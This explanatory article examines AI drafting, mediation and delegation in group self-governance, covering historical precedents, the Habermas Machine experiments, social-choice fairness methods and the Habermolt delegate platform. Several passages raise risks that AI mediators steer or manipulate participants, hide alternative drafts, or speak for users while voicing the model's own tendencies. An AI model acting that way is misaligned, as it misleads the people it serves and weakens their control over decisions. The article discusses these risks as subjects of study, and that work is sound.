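# AI as mediator or participant in collective self-governance: who drafts the proposals and who decides

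## Who proposes and who decides when a group governs itself

In collective self-governance, the members of a group make and change the rules that bind them. Cooperatives, clubs, unions, towns and states all practise it. *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) sets out a formal scheme for self-governing communities that covers electing officers and boards, setting rates, budgets and priorities, drafting bylaws, and amending the constitution. In such decisions, members nearly always vote on a proposal, which is a specific text, number or allocation that someone has already prepared and put to the group for adoption.

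Until recently, only people could write a proposal in ordinary language. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do this too, and can speak, rank options and vote on a person's behalf. A group that uses them has to decide how much of the work it can hand over and still govern itself.

### The stages of a collective decision

A hypothetical neighbourhood association of 150 households has bylaws that date from 1985 and contain nothing about short-term rentals, car chargers or online meetings. Its members agree on little except that the bylaws need rewriting.

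The board first has to gather views. It would normally send out a survey and hold a meeting or two, which the usual twenty people attend. An AI could instead interview every household, ask follow-up questions and sort the answers.

Next, somebody must draft the proposal, which means turning "I don't mind rentals as long as it isn't every weekend" into a clause with a number in it. Two or three volunteers usually do this, perhaps with a lawyer, and it can take them months. An AI could write one full draft, or five competing ones, from the interviews in minutes and revise them as complaints come in.

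If there are rival drafts, the members have to choose among them. An AI could rank the drafts on behalf of households that do not turn up. It could also predict which draft would win the most support and present only that one. The AI would then be making part of the choice itself, because the members would never see the other drafts.

Ratifying is the formal vote that turns the surviving text into a rule. If the vote fails, the 1985 bylaws stay in force as the status quo, meaning whatever applies when a group adopts nothing. Groups often require more support to ratify a basic rule. In Shapiro and Talmon's example of a cooperative of five freelancers, a new budget needs three members who prefer it to the current one, and a change to the constitution needs four. An AI could cast a household's vote by proxy or, if the association ever allowed it, a vote of its own.

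The last stage is revision. Two summers later the rental clause turns out to be unworkable, and someone has to notice, collect the grievances and propose an amendment. An AI could do this continuously, so that the text changes whenever enough members change their minds. It is unclear whether anyone would want bylaws that change this way.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, divide the process differently, into three stages they call representation, aggregation and revision. Their aggregation stage includes both writing candidate texts and choosing among them. That suits the system they built, in which the same agents do both jobs, but it obscures the distinction between proposing and deciding, which most of the disagreement about AI in self-governance concerns.

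Recent technology has changed drafting more than any other stage. Large language models are neural networks trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions in plain language. They made machine drafting possible because they can process hundreds of comments in people's own words and produce a coherent text that responds to them, whereas earlier software could combine only votes, scores and ticked boxes.

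The gain in speed is uneven, though. As Low and colleagues point out, an AI can digest thousands of opinions, but the people who hold them must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so their attention sets the limit. This is the main reason some researchers want AI to stand in for the members as well as write for them.

### Four roles for an AI

Here, a "principal" is a person whose views and interests the process is meant to serve and who has a right to decide. Every member of the association is a principal.

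A facilitator runs the discussion by giving people turns, asking questions and summarizing what they have said. It has no vote and need not draft proposals. A mediator also has no vote, but it does draft proposals, aiming for a text that several principals can accept. The best-known AI example is the Habermas Machine, which writes statements for a group to endorse and revises them after criticism. In practice the two roles overlap, because a summary that everyone accepts is close to being a draft.

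A delegate acts for one person, stating their views, ranking options or writing proposals on their behalf. Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a public website where agents do this for absent users. They insist that such agents "do not hold perspectives of their own" and that whatever an agent writes is a means of getting its user's view into the process.

Finally, an AI can be a participant, meaning that its own opinions or votes count as input to the decision, as a human participant's do. Unlike a delegate, it does not speak for anyone else. This distinction blurs if a delegate's words reflect the underlying model's habits more than the person it acts for, because the model is then contributing its own input even though no one decided that it should.

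| Role | Drafts proposals? | Votes? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Not necessarily | No | The group, or whoever convened it |
| Mediator | Yes | No | Several principals at once |
| Delegate | It may, for its principal | Where the rules allow, in its principal's name | One principal |
| Voice of its own | It may | Only if the group grants it a vote | No principal; in practice, whoever builds and configures it |

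Problems tend to start in the last column. A delegate that misstates its principal's view wrongs an identifiable person, who can complain, but if a mediator's draft slightly favours half the members, none of the other half may notice that they have been wronged.

### Drafters without a vote, before AI

The idea that one party should write the rules and another should pass them is old. *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), James Harrington's design for an English republic, illustrates it with two girls sharing a cake. One cuts and the other chooses, so the first girl cuts evenly because her friend would otherwise take the larger piece.

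Harrington designed a state on the same plan. He supposed that about six of any twenty men will be wiser than the rest. The six should debate and frame proposals, and the other fourteen should vote on them. A council with both powers would be like a girl who cuts the cake and then picks her piece, who might as well keep all of it. Harrington's formula was "the senate proposing, the people resolving, and the magistracy executing", where the magistracy is the officials who carry out the law.

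Harrington was just as strict that the people should not debate. He blamed the ruin of Athens on its assembly debating as well as voting, and credited Sparta's long life to an assembly that only voted. This ban on debate is hard to reconcile with any theory that values discussion among citizens.

Harrington's cake example also proves less than he wanted. A girl with two pieces in front of her can always take the better one, but an assembly with one bill in front of it can only pass the bill or keep the status quo. If the status quo is bad enough, the senate can demand a lot in return for replacing it. Influence that comes from choosing what goes to the vote is called agenda power, and agenda-setting theory is an attempt to work out how large it is. The example is weaker still when the drafter is an AI. The girl cuts evenly because she will eat whatever her friend leaves. A language model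 gets no share of the association's budget (its maker may have interests, but they lie elsewhere), so if its drafts are fair, something other than the cake rule has to make them so.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted laws to be drafted by someone with no stake in them. He worried that a person who commands both the laws and the people will write laws that serve his own passions. His ideal lawgiver would understand every human passion and feel none of them, and its happiness would not depend on ours. "It would take gods to give men laws," he concluded, but a people could at least keep a human drafter away from power. Lycurgus, for example, gave up the throne of Sparta before he gave the city its laws. Most Greek towns asked foreigners to write theirs, and Geneva, Rousseau's birthplace, did the same and benefited from it.

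Rousseau argued that whoever draws up the laws has, or should have, "no right of legislation", and that the people cannot give this right away even if they want to. In his view, only the general will, roughly the will of the citizens as a body directed at their common good, can bind individuals, and nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. He cited the decemvirs, the ten men Rome appointed to write its laws in the fifth century BC, who told the Romans that nothing they proposed "can pass into law without your consent".

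A page later, Rousseau describes a problem with using this passage to justify AI drafting. He thought that a people without good laws would be unable to recognise them. The lawgiver cannot compel the citizens, and they cannot understand his reasons, so he attributes his laws to the gods and succeeds by "persuading without convincing". The citizens vote freely and the drafter has no formal power, yet they adopt the text for reasons they cannot check. An AI drafter that is more fluent than most of its readers raises the same difficulty, even without an appeal to divine authority.

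Harrington and Rousseau never saw such a drafter at work, but dated records and drafts survive from the Camp David summit of September 1978, where the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel. The summit is the famous example of the single negotiating text, also called the one-text method. Instead of the parties exchanging rival demands, a mediator writes one draft, asks each side what is wrong with it, and revises it. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and traces its use by President Jimmy Carter.

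On the second day of the summit, Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, presented a paper that Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, found unacceptable. By the evening of the third day, Sadat had declared a stalemate. Carter (1982) recalled in *Keeping Faith* that he had already told Begin that he himself had the right and the duty to put forward compromises. Begin objected to any American text, but Carter went ahead with one.

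Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, wrote an early draft of *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David* on 9 September. He worded it as a finished agreement, writing that Sadat and Begin "have agreed on the following framework" and leaving a blank for the closing date. The draft also repeated a United Nations resolution's phrase "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", which Begin later told Carter he would never sign.

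According to the official chronology, the US State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the Israelis received the American draft on 10 September and argued over it until three in the morning. Carter added the changes he agreed with and went through the revised paper with Sadat later that day. Egyptian officials thought it was a retreat from earlier American positions and handed over written comments on the 12th. On the 13th, Carter redrafted the framework with Aharon Barak of the Israeli delegation and Osama el-Baz of the Egyptian delegation for nearly nine hours, then for two more in the evening. Redrafting continued until the 17th, when the leaders signed two framework documents at the White House.

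The textbook picture, in which the mediator writes the drafts and the parties only criticise, therefore fits only the first few days. Carter was also not neutral. He described his role as "mediator and active negotiator", and he wanted a stable Middle East with less Soviet influence. Begin complained that the Americans sided with Egypt over the Israeli settlements in Sinai, which he thought improper for mediators, though Israel had the advantage of seeing the framework draft first. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit reports that successive drafts survive in an ambassador's file, but that no official record of the American delegation's internal discussions has been found. Historians can see what changed between drafts but often have to rely on memoirs for the reasons.

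Each party did have one solid protection, the ability to refuse to sign. Members of an association have less protection, because a majority can adopt new bylaws over the objections of the rest. A draft that pleases 80 households out of 150 may pass without the other 70 having helped write it.

### Where opinions divide

There are four main positions on AI's role in proposing and deciding. The first is that AI should draft and people should decide, so that members get a better text and keep the vote. The second is that AI should take part in the deliberation itself, either as a delegate for people who lack the time or as a participant with something to add. The third, represented by Shapiro and Talmon, is that the source of a proposal is irrelevant if the rule for admitting and adopting proposals is sound. Their scheme specifies "admissibility rather than provenance". The fourth, which opposes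 the other three, is that people should keep doing the drafting, because working out the text is itself part of governing.

They disagree on three questions. How much power does a proposer have if the members can always vote no? Can a mediator be neutral among the people it drafts for, and could those people tell if it were not? Does a group do better with one shared mediator or with a delegate for each person?

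## The case for an AI that drafts while people decide

On the mediator view, an AI drafts proposals but has no authority over the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine. They describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people may criticise, refine, and then approve or reject, and they do not want it to make binding policy. They think some of its most practical early uses may be in neighbourhood associations, school boards and universities, where members already vote and somebody has to reconcile their views first.

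Tessler and colleagues open with the American system for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, it took into account how long a patient had waited and how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. Critics asked whether it was fair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. Public consultations with many rounds of feedback led to a new ten-variable formula, which doctors and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years, and Tessler and colleagues would like consultation of that quality to take far less time.

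### Fishkin's trilemma

The attraction goes beyond speed. Tessler and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty using a trilemma from James Fishkin, the political scientist behind the deliberative poll. A democratic process should count each voice equally, include as many people as possible, and get them to think the issue through. In Fishkin's view these goals conflict, so a process that does well on two tends to fail on the third.

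A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but it doesn't require people to think about the issue before voting. An online forum is open to everyone and has plenty of argument, but organised groups and people with time to spare can dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample receives information about an issue, discusses it in moderated groups, and answers the same questions before and after. This process is equal and thoughtful, but it costs too much per person to run with a whole city.

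The clearest advantage of an AI mediator is the number of people who can participate. A person can merge five opinions into one text in several minutes, but not a thousand. A language model can merge a thousand if they fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The largest context windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

An AI mediator could also make deliberation more equal. In a meeting, confident speakers have more than their share of influence. If everyone writes to the mediator in private, and the software gives each person's preferences the same weight, fluency and status should matter less. The weighting rule is explicit, so a group could inspect it, or change it to give minorities more say. This assumes that the software interprets everyone's writing equally well. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may misinterpret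 people who write in non-standard English or in another language, and suggest showing participants the preferences the model has inferred so that they can correct them.

The argument that DeepMind's mediator could improve the quality of deliberation depends mostly on features that nobody has yet added. The system does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues propose an assistant that answers questions about the topic beforehand, and a coach for people who find it hard to put their views into words. They also warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier.

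### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and reports the experiments on which most later claims depend.

A typical session lasts about 15 minutes and involves five people and a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The five never talk to each other. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually a position with a reason, and the average opinion is 65 words long. The system then writes a text for the whole group, as some human mediators do after meeting each party alone, a practice known as caucus mediation.

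One language model reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements, each meant to express a position the whole group could endorse. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 statements. The software treats the five predicted rankings as ballots, runs an election, and keeps only the winner. It runs this procedure several times, normally four, and shows the group the winners.

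The people then rank the four statements, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each person writes a critique of the winner, again in private. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write a new set of statements, which the group ranks as before. At the end, each person says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the options two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement head to head always wins. The method also keeps duplicates from splitting the vote, so if every voter treats ten drafts as interchangeable, having all ten on the ballot does not help an eleventh win.

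For each human vote, the machine writes 64 drafts and discards 60 based on a prediction of how the group would vote. The people then choose among the remaining four. How much this matters depends on how different the discarded drafts were from those four. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues conceded that the original design does nothing to encourage variety among the candidates, apart from checking that the model does not offer the same one twice. They would like the candidates to reflect the spread of opinion in the group.

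To train the two models, the researchers had 2,473 people in 578 groups discuss 1,630 questions. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that dates from 2022. The model that writes has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learned from statements that participants had rated highly. The model that predicts has only 1.4 billion. It learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs, and it gives every statement a score *r* for every person. Training fits the scores to a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers statement A to statement B is

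*e*^(*r*_A) / (*e*^(*r*_A) + *e*^(*r*_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that the person will prefer A about 73% of the time.

Prediction mattered more than writing. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to winning people's endorsement. The small predictor outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that had only written instructions. Models have improved so much since then that this result is little help in choosing one today, but it is a reason to test how well a mediator predicts people as well as how well it writes.

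### The 2024 experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. In each round, the group saw one statement from its human mediator and one from the machine. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

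That is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 raters judged them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. The experiment did not compare the machine with anyone of Carter's experience. It also did not test the repeated redrafting that his method at Camp David relied on, because the researchers left out the critique stage and neither side wrote a second draft.

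Other experiments did test revision. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and took them more effort, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a machine that had been given the critiques with statements from one that had not. These participants preferred the statements that took the critiques into account.

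In the same three sets of groups, people agreed more after the sessions. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. Since one person changing sides moves a group's score by 40, this is roughly a net change of one person for every five discussions. In one of the sets, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. However, participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, and in 30% they said they had moved closer to the group.

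To test whether reading other people's opinions would have increased agreement without a mediator, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement did not change. This shows that exposure to other views is not enough, but the participants did not talk to each other or write critiques, so it leaves open whether the machine would do better than five people talking around a table. Views also converged about as much in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the effect may come from caucus mediation in general rather than from the machine in particular.

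A mediator could please most of a group by ignoring the rest. To test for this, the researchers used a language model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, and placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated which mix of minority and majority opinions came closest to the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Probably the first draft suited the majority, the minority objected, and the mediator revised the statement to address those objections.

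People's views tended to move toward the majority instead, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. The minority therefore gained influence over the wording but lost some supporters, and whether that is fair depends on why those people changed their minds. A statement that everyone endorses can also hide disagreement about the issue.

The last experiment used a sample closer to the UK population. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people who matched the country in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Agreement rose, as it had before. On some questions, groups that had no contact with each other shifted in the same direction. Support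 for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no statistical link between these shifts and the lean of the machine's statements, but nine questions are too few to rule out steering.

### Larger groups and real disputes

All these groups had five members or fewer, and their agreements had no consequences. Proponents of AI mediation hope to use it with larger groups and for decisions that do have consequences, and in 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged several risks. A machine designed to win the approval of a thousand people may write something short and bland. A summary of a thousand opinions is hard to check for views the model invented. Participants may exaggerate their opinions to pull the text their way, and some may get better at it after a few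 sessions. Others may distrust any text an algorithm wrote, however good it is.

To handle large groups, they suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements in clusters of ten, and merge the ten results into one. Anyone could read the statements at each level and see where a point had dropped out. But layering can shut out a minority that is spread evenly across the tables. If two people at every table hold a view, a fifth of the residents share it, yet it never reaches the next level if it loses at each table. The same minority would fare better if its members sat together.

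*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most striking use outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part. Some of the Palestinians came from Gaza or the West Bank, while others held Israeli citizenship. The team combined language models with bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that people on different sides approve of. This produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with. Getting that level of agreement on each side is much harder than getting an overall majority. But people who already work for peace are the most likely on either side to agree, and these participants spoke only for themselves and could not bind anyone else.

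Researchers have also tried AI mediators in two-party disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a 2026 experiment, people recruited online played a seller in a dispute with a buyer. Some had no mediator, some had another recruit as mediator, and some had a language model instructed to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The human mediators were again crowd workers, so the experiment cannot show how the AI compares with professionals.

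### A slate of statements instead of one text

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that everybody can accept. On a question such as abortion, there may be no useful statement of that kind. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore ask an AI for several statements, which may contradict each other but must together represent the population proportionally.

The name combines generative AI with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Classical theory takes the options as given, and Fish and colleagues use the 2016 Brexit referendum to show why that can be a problem. Voters could choose to stay in the European Union or leave it, and no compromise could win, however popular, because none was on the ballot. A language model can write the missing options and estimate how people would rate an option that did not exist when they gave their views.

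Fish and colleagues first prove that their method gives a fair result, assuming the model can perfectly predict any person's rating of any statement and always write the statement that best suits a given set of people. They then measure how far a real model falls short of that assumption.

Their standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. Suppose a slate of *k* statements must represent *n* people, with each person assigned to one statement and each statement assigned *n*/*k* people, up to rounding. An assignment fails if, for some possible statement and some rating level, at least *n*/*k* people would all rate that statement at or above that level but rate their assigned statements below it. A slate is fair if at least one assignment does not fail.

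If the association of 150 households uses a slate of five statements about short-term rentals, each statement represents 30 households. The slate is unfair if 30 households would all give top marks to "rentals are fine up to 60 nights a year", but the slate has nothing like it and none of them would give top marks to the statement they were assigned. A group of 29 would be too small to make this complaint. The standard is also weaker than it first sounds, because the 30 have no complaint if even one of them is assigned a statement that household would give top marks.

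The method builds the slate one statement at a time. In each round, it finds the statement and the 30 households for which the lowest rating among the 30 is as high as possible, adds the statement to the slate, and sets those households aside. It then repeats this with the rest. To see why this works, suppose that 30 households had a valid complaint, and consider the round in which the method first set one of them aside. All 30 were still available, so the method could have chosen their favoured statement, which they all rate at the top level. The households it set aside in that round must therefore all rate the chosen statement at the top level too. Since one of them is among the 30 complaining, the complaint is not valid.

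Real models only approximate this. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and had OpenAI's GPT-4o do both tasks. Its predictions of how people would rate statements on a seven-level scale were off by an average of 0.93 levels. The resulting slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each. Eighty-four said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

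For comparison, the researchers also gave all the answers to GPT-4o and simply asked for five representative statements. This slate scored 78 out of 100. For both slates, they assigned people to statements in whichever way produced the highest average rating, which raises both scores. They also looked for groups with a complaint about either slate, using the other slate's statements as the alternatives. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for GPT-4o's, fewer than the 20 needed for a valid complaint. On this evidence, the elaborate method gives a small improvement. Its main advantage is that people can check the result against a stated standard, which a simple request to a chatbot doesn't provide.

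Fish and colleagues suggest how a group could run such a check when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on statements written by other participants alongside the AI's slate. The group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint, so that "the voters, not machines, have the final word". This is one of the few proposals for AI as a mediator in which human drafts compete directly with the machine's.

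The method can also work for large populations. Fish and colleagues prove that when opinions follow patterns, as real ones do, a random sample of people will almost certainly be enough to produce a fair slate. The sample size depends on the number of statements and the complexity of the opinions, not on the size of the population, so a country would need no larger a sample than a town. If opinions had no pattern, a model that could read opinions from only an eighth of the population at a time would need an impossible number of attempts to guarantee a fair slate.

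In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so a group can ask for a slate of at most 100 words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each side includes everyone's view but gives a false picture of the group. Under the new rule, the nine are entitled to 90 of the 100 words. They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, whereas the original proof stopped applying. On four datasets drawn from drug reviews and an online deliberation about improving a city, their tool beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

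A slate gives the members an accurate account of where they stand before anybody writes the rental clause. It does not settle what the clause should say, because the association cannot adopt five clauses at once.

### Protecting minorities when there can be only one text

When the group must end up with a single text, proportional space does not help a minority, which needs another kind of protection. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Habermas Machine does not provide it. The Schulze method will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The weights of 0.29 and 0.36 are averages over many discussions, so they do not guarantee the minority any protection in a particular one.

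In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable, the Schulze method in effect counts them as a single option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

Chooi and colleagues would give every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 30% of the members can block a statement if there is a set of alternatives, amounting to more than 70% of everything the model might write, that all of them like better. In general, a coalition *T* among *n* voters blocks a statement when the share of alternatives that every member of *T* prefers to it is greater than

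1 − |*T*|/*n*.

The statements that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. In the example, 99% of the alternatives are better than the insult for the people it targets, so any group of them with more than 1% of the votes can block it.

One way to find such a statement is to go through the voters in random order and let each strike out an equal share of the alternatives, starting with those they like least. At least one alternative always survives if the shares add up to slightly less than the whole. A model can write an unlimited number of statements, so in practice the method works on a sample, whose size depends on how exact the guarantee has to be, not on the number of voters. In simulations with invented voters, the Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes picked statements that a sizeable coalition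 would have blocked. Language models that wrote a compromise directly did well when the researchers had fitted them to the population, but noticeably worse otherwise.

This protection depends on what the model tends to write. If it produces insults half the time, the insulted minority needs more than half the votes to block one. Chooi and colleagues accept that the veto means little unless voters find the model's range of statements broadly acceptable, which gives considerable power to whoever sets up the model.

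Another approach applies fairness criteria as the statement is written. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each word, or piece of a word, as a small collective decision. The software searches for continuations that serve the least satisfied person well, or that balance everyone's satisfaction, so it does not have to rely on finding a good compromise among finished drafts.

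### Assistance instead of delegation

All these designs assume that people should go on forming and defending their own opinions. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, defend that assumption in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They propose four principles for AI in democratic settings:

- **Agency and autonomy.** People must be able to reflect and choose without manipulation. AI may inform their choices but should not make them.
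- **Mutual respect.** AI can flag offensive language and suggest other wordings, so long as it does not suppress real disagreement.
- **Equality and inclusiveness.** Everyone should have the same chance to contribute, whatever their language or education, and no person, bot or elite group should dominate.
- **Augmenting active citizenship.** AI should help people find information, state their positions and understand each other. It should not take over the responsibilities of a citizen.

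Of the alternatives, they reject liquid democracy most firmly. It lets people vote on an issue themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. They cite experiments in which delegation did worse than having everyone vote, and worse than letting people abstain. Voters find it hard to judge who would make a good delegate, and a few delegates end up with many of the votes. Their more basic objection is that delegation changes who decides without improving the thinking that comes before the vote. They think people come to understand their opponents, and to accept decisions that go against them, by taking part in the argument.

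If that is right, it also counts against some AI mediators. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish an AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from one that writes the statement of agreement itself, and they warn that the second kind risks substituting for deliberation. The Habermas Machine is the second kind, yet they cite it as an example of how AI can identify emerging consensus and do not say how it fits the distinction. Their recommended safeguards offer a partial answer. They say that people should validate whatever the AI writes, that the AI should present several options instead of a single recommendation, that its help should be optional, and that the process should include enough friction to keep people engaged. The Habermas Machine has some of these safeguards, since people choose among four statements and criticise the winner. A board that used an AI to write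 one finished set of bylaws and put it to a yes-or-no vote would have very few of them.

The case against delegation also applies only partly to AI. The experiments concern votes that people hand to other people. An AI that acts for one person does not collect anyone else's vote, and that person can correct it, so the concentration of votes and the difficulty of choosing a good delegate do not carry over directly. The loss of civic learning does, but avoiding it takes up every member's time, which Low and colleagues set out to save.

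## The case for AI that takes part in the deliberation

An AI mediator shortens the months that volunteers spend drafting, but taking part still requires everyone else's time. In the association of 150 households, someone in each home must write an opinion, read the drafts, criticise one and return to vote, then repeat this for the next bylaw. The people who do this may well be the twenty who already attend meetings. If attention limits participation, faster drafting won't increase it. An AI delegate that knows a person's views could take part while that person is at work.

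Every large society already accepts a similar trade-off when it elects people to handle public business. Low and colleagues say this creates a legitimacy gap, because people do not make the decisions themselves. An AI delegate would act for one person, who could correct it the same day, whereas a councillor acts for thousands of residents who disagree with each other and can replace her only every few years.

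Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, add two cases in which spare time would not be enough. Some topics require training that most people lack, and some decisions depend on information that a company or government cannot readily share with the public. A delegate might be able to use such information, but the person it represents could not then fully check what it had done.

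### What a delegate has to get right

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI delegate represents a person well if the group reaches an outcome as good, in the participants' own eyes, as the one it would have reached with that person present. They prefer this test to checking whether the delegate writes what the person would have written, because that check can reject a delegate whose different wording doesn't affect the result and accept one whose small deviations compound over several steps of a discussion.

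To state this formally, let π* be the behaviour of the real people and π̃ the behaviour of the same group with delegates in some or all of their places. A procedure τ, such as a mediator or a voting rule, turns what they say into an outcome ω. *Q*(ω) is what that outcome is worth to the participants, E is an average over the ways the discussion might go, and *L* measures the difference between two such averages. The delegates' shortfall is

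max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π*, E[*Q*(ω)] under π̃ ).

A shortfall of zero means perfect representation. Because the measure takes the maximum shortfall across the set of procedures, a delegate scores well only if it performs well under all of them.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine project, with 2,290 participants. They trained language models to write only a person's critique of the draft statement, based on that person's opinion, and gave the mediator these critiques in place of one participant's or everyone's. Untrained models made the final statements noticeably worse for the people they replaced, while trained ones did little or no damage. However, another model estimated how much people would value the statements, so nobody confirmed that they would have been content with the result. The models also relied on opinions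 the participants had written themselves, which are harder to replace than critiques.

When the researchers replaced a single critique, it made little difference which model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques. This exposes a weakness in applying the definition. If a procedure ignores what a person says, any delegate will lead to the same outcome, even one that misstates all of the person's views. The maximum in the formula should guard against this, but the experiment used only one mediator. Jarrett and colleagues meant their delegates for simulation, such as testing a procedure before real people use it, and did not recommend them as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision.

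### How Habermolt works

Low and colleagues, who reported on Habermolt in May 2026, gave members of the public AI delegates. A user first chats with an agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it learns in a free-text memory. The agent takes this memory into every deliberation. Users can also connect an agent they run themselves.

The user then sets a schedule, called a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory good enough to represent the user. The user may not know that it has joined. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews the user about that topic first.

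Once it has joined, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions tell it to open with a clear claim, avoid words like "however", and say that it has no clear position if the memory gives no guidance. It can read everyone else's opinions, and it may write a candidate statement for the whole group if it judges that an important position is missing. The drafting therefore falls to the delegates, with no central mediator. Each agent ranks all the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the current winner. (In a comparison of ten ways to produce a statement, AI judges rated this one the most representative.)

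New candidate statements can arrive after most agents have ranked the old ones. The platform inserts each new statement at the median of every existing ranking, so if an agent has ranked four statements, the fifth goes in third place until the agent next reviews its list. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but a new statement starts ahead of any statement that most agents ranked in the bottom half of their lists, before any of those agents has considered the new one.

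Deliberations have no rounds and stay open unless their creator closes them. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and each edit triggers a recount. The platform sends users a weekly email to bring them back. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with its memory and scores each action for the risk that it misrepresents the user. The email starts with the riskiest.

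### What the Habermolt figures show about faithfulness

By the time of the report, the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, with texts that have the same meaning scoring close to 1. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the words "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user.

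Agents that users ran themselves scored 0.747, so the similarity does not seem to come from one model or one company's settings. Agents with longer memories, and so more information about their users, wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own tendencies on a topic instead of the information it has about the user.

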